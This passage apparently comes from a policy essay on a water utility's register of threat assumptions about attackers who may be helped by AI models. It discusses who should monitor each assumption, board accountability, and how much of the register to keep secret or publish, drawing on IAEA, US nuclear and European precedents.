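A workable division would assign each assumption to whoever can best observe whether it still holds. Developers are the first to learn that a model has passed a test for dangerous capabilities or that someone has stolen its weights. Governments know most about the groups that might attack, and they decide what help to provide. Only the utility can find out how long its crew takes to respond on a Sunday. The utility needs developers and governments to tell it about most of the events that should make it revise its assumptions, so it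 should ask in advance who will tell it and how quickly.

Within each organisation, responsibility extends to the board and executives. The Five Eyes agencies call cyber risk a core business risk and tell these leaders that having controls isn't enough unless they are confident the controls will work in a real incident. At the utility, the control engineer can be responsible for the six-hour assumption, but the board has to decide whether a 30-minute margin is acceptable.

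### What should stay secret?

An attacker could read the utility's register and learn how long the crew takes, when help arrives and how much time the plan allows. The IAEA tells states to protect a design basis threat as sensitive information for this sort of reason. The Federal Reserve publishes the scenarios for its bank stress tests, but this does little harm because a recession, unlike an attack, isn't planned by someone who could use them.

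Secrecy has drawbacks too. As the American nuclear rules show, outsiders can't judge whether a hidden assumption is strong or weak. Other utilities can't adopt good assumptions they haven't seen.

The rows need different levels of secrecy. Most of what the utility knows about AI models is already public, so publishing its reasoning on access would reveal little about the plant. Publishing the exact values is riskier, because a group that learns the utility has prepared for three people could recruit six, and a group that knows which AI model the utility assumed could wait for a better model. The rows on warning, response and outside help describe the plant's weaknesses and should go only to people who need them. The triggers also need some protection, because attackers who knew them could avoid setting them off, or set them off repeatedly until the staff stopped paying attention.

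The utility can show the whole register to its regulator and to an independent reviewer who has no stake in the budget. It could then publish how it chose its assumptions, when it last reviewed them, who checked them, and whether it weakened any because of cost. In the American nuclear case, outsiders most wanted to know about weakening due to cost. Under the European code, signatories similarly publish summaries of their safety frameworks where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove details whose publication would weaken their safeguards.

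Too much secrecy can also keep the plan from the people who have to carry it out. The IAEA wants authorities to have a way of sharing threat information with operators, especially when a threat changes too quickly for a full review. At the water plant, the duty operator doesn't need to know the attackers' assumed budget, but does need access at any hour to the signed page that gives the operator permission to act alone.
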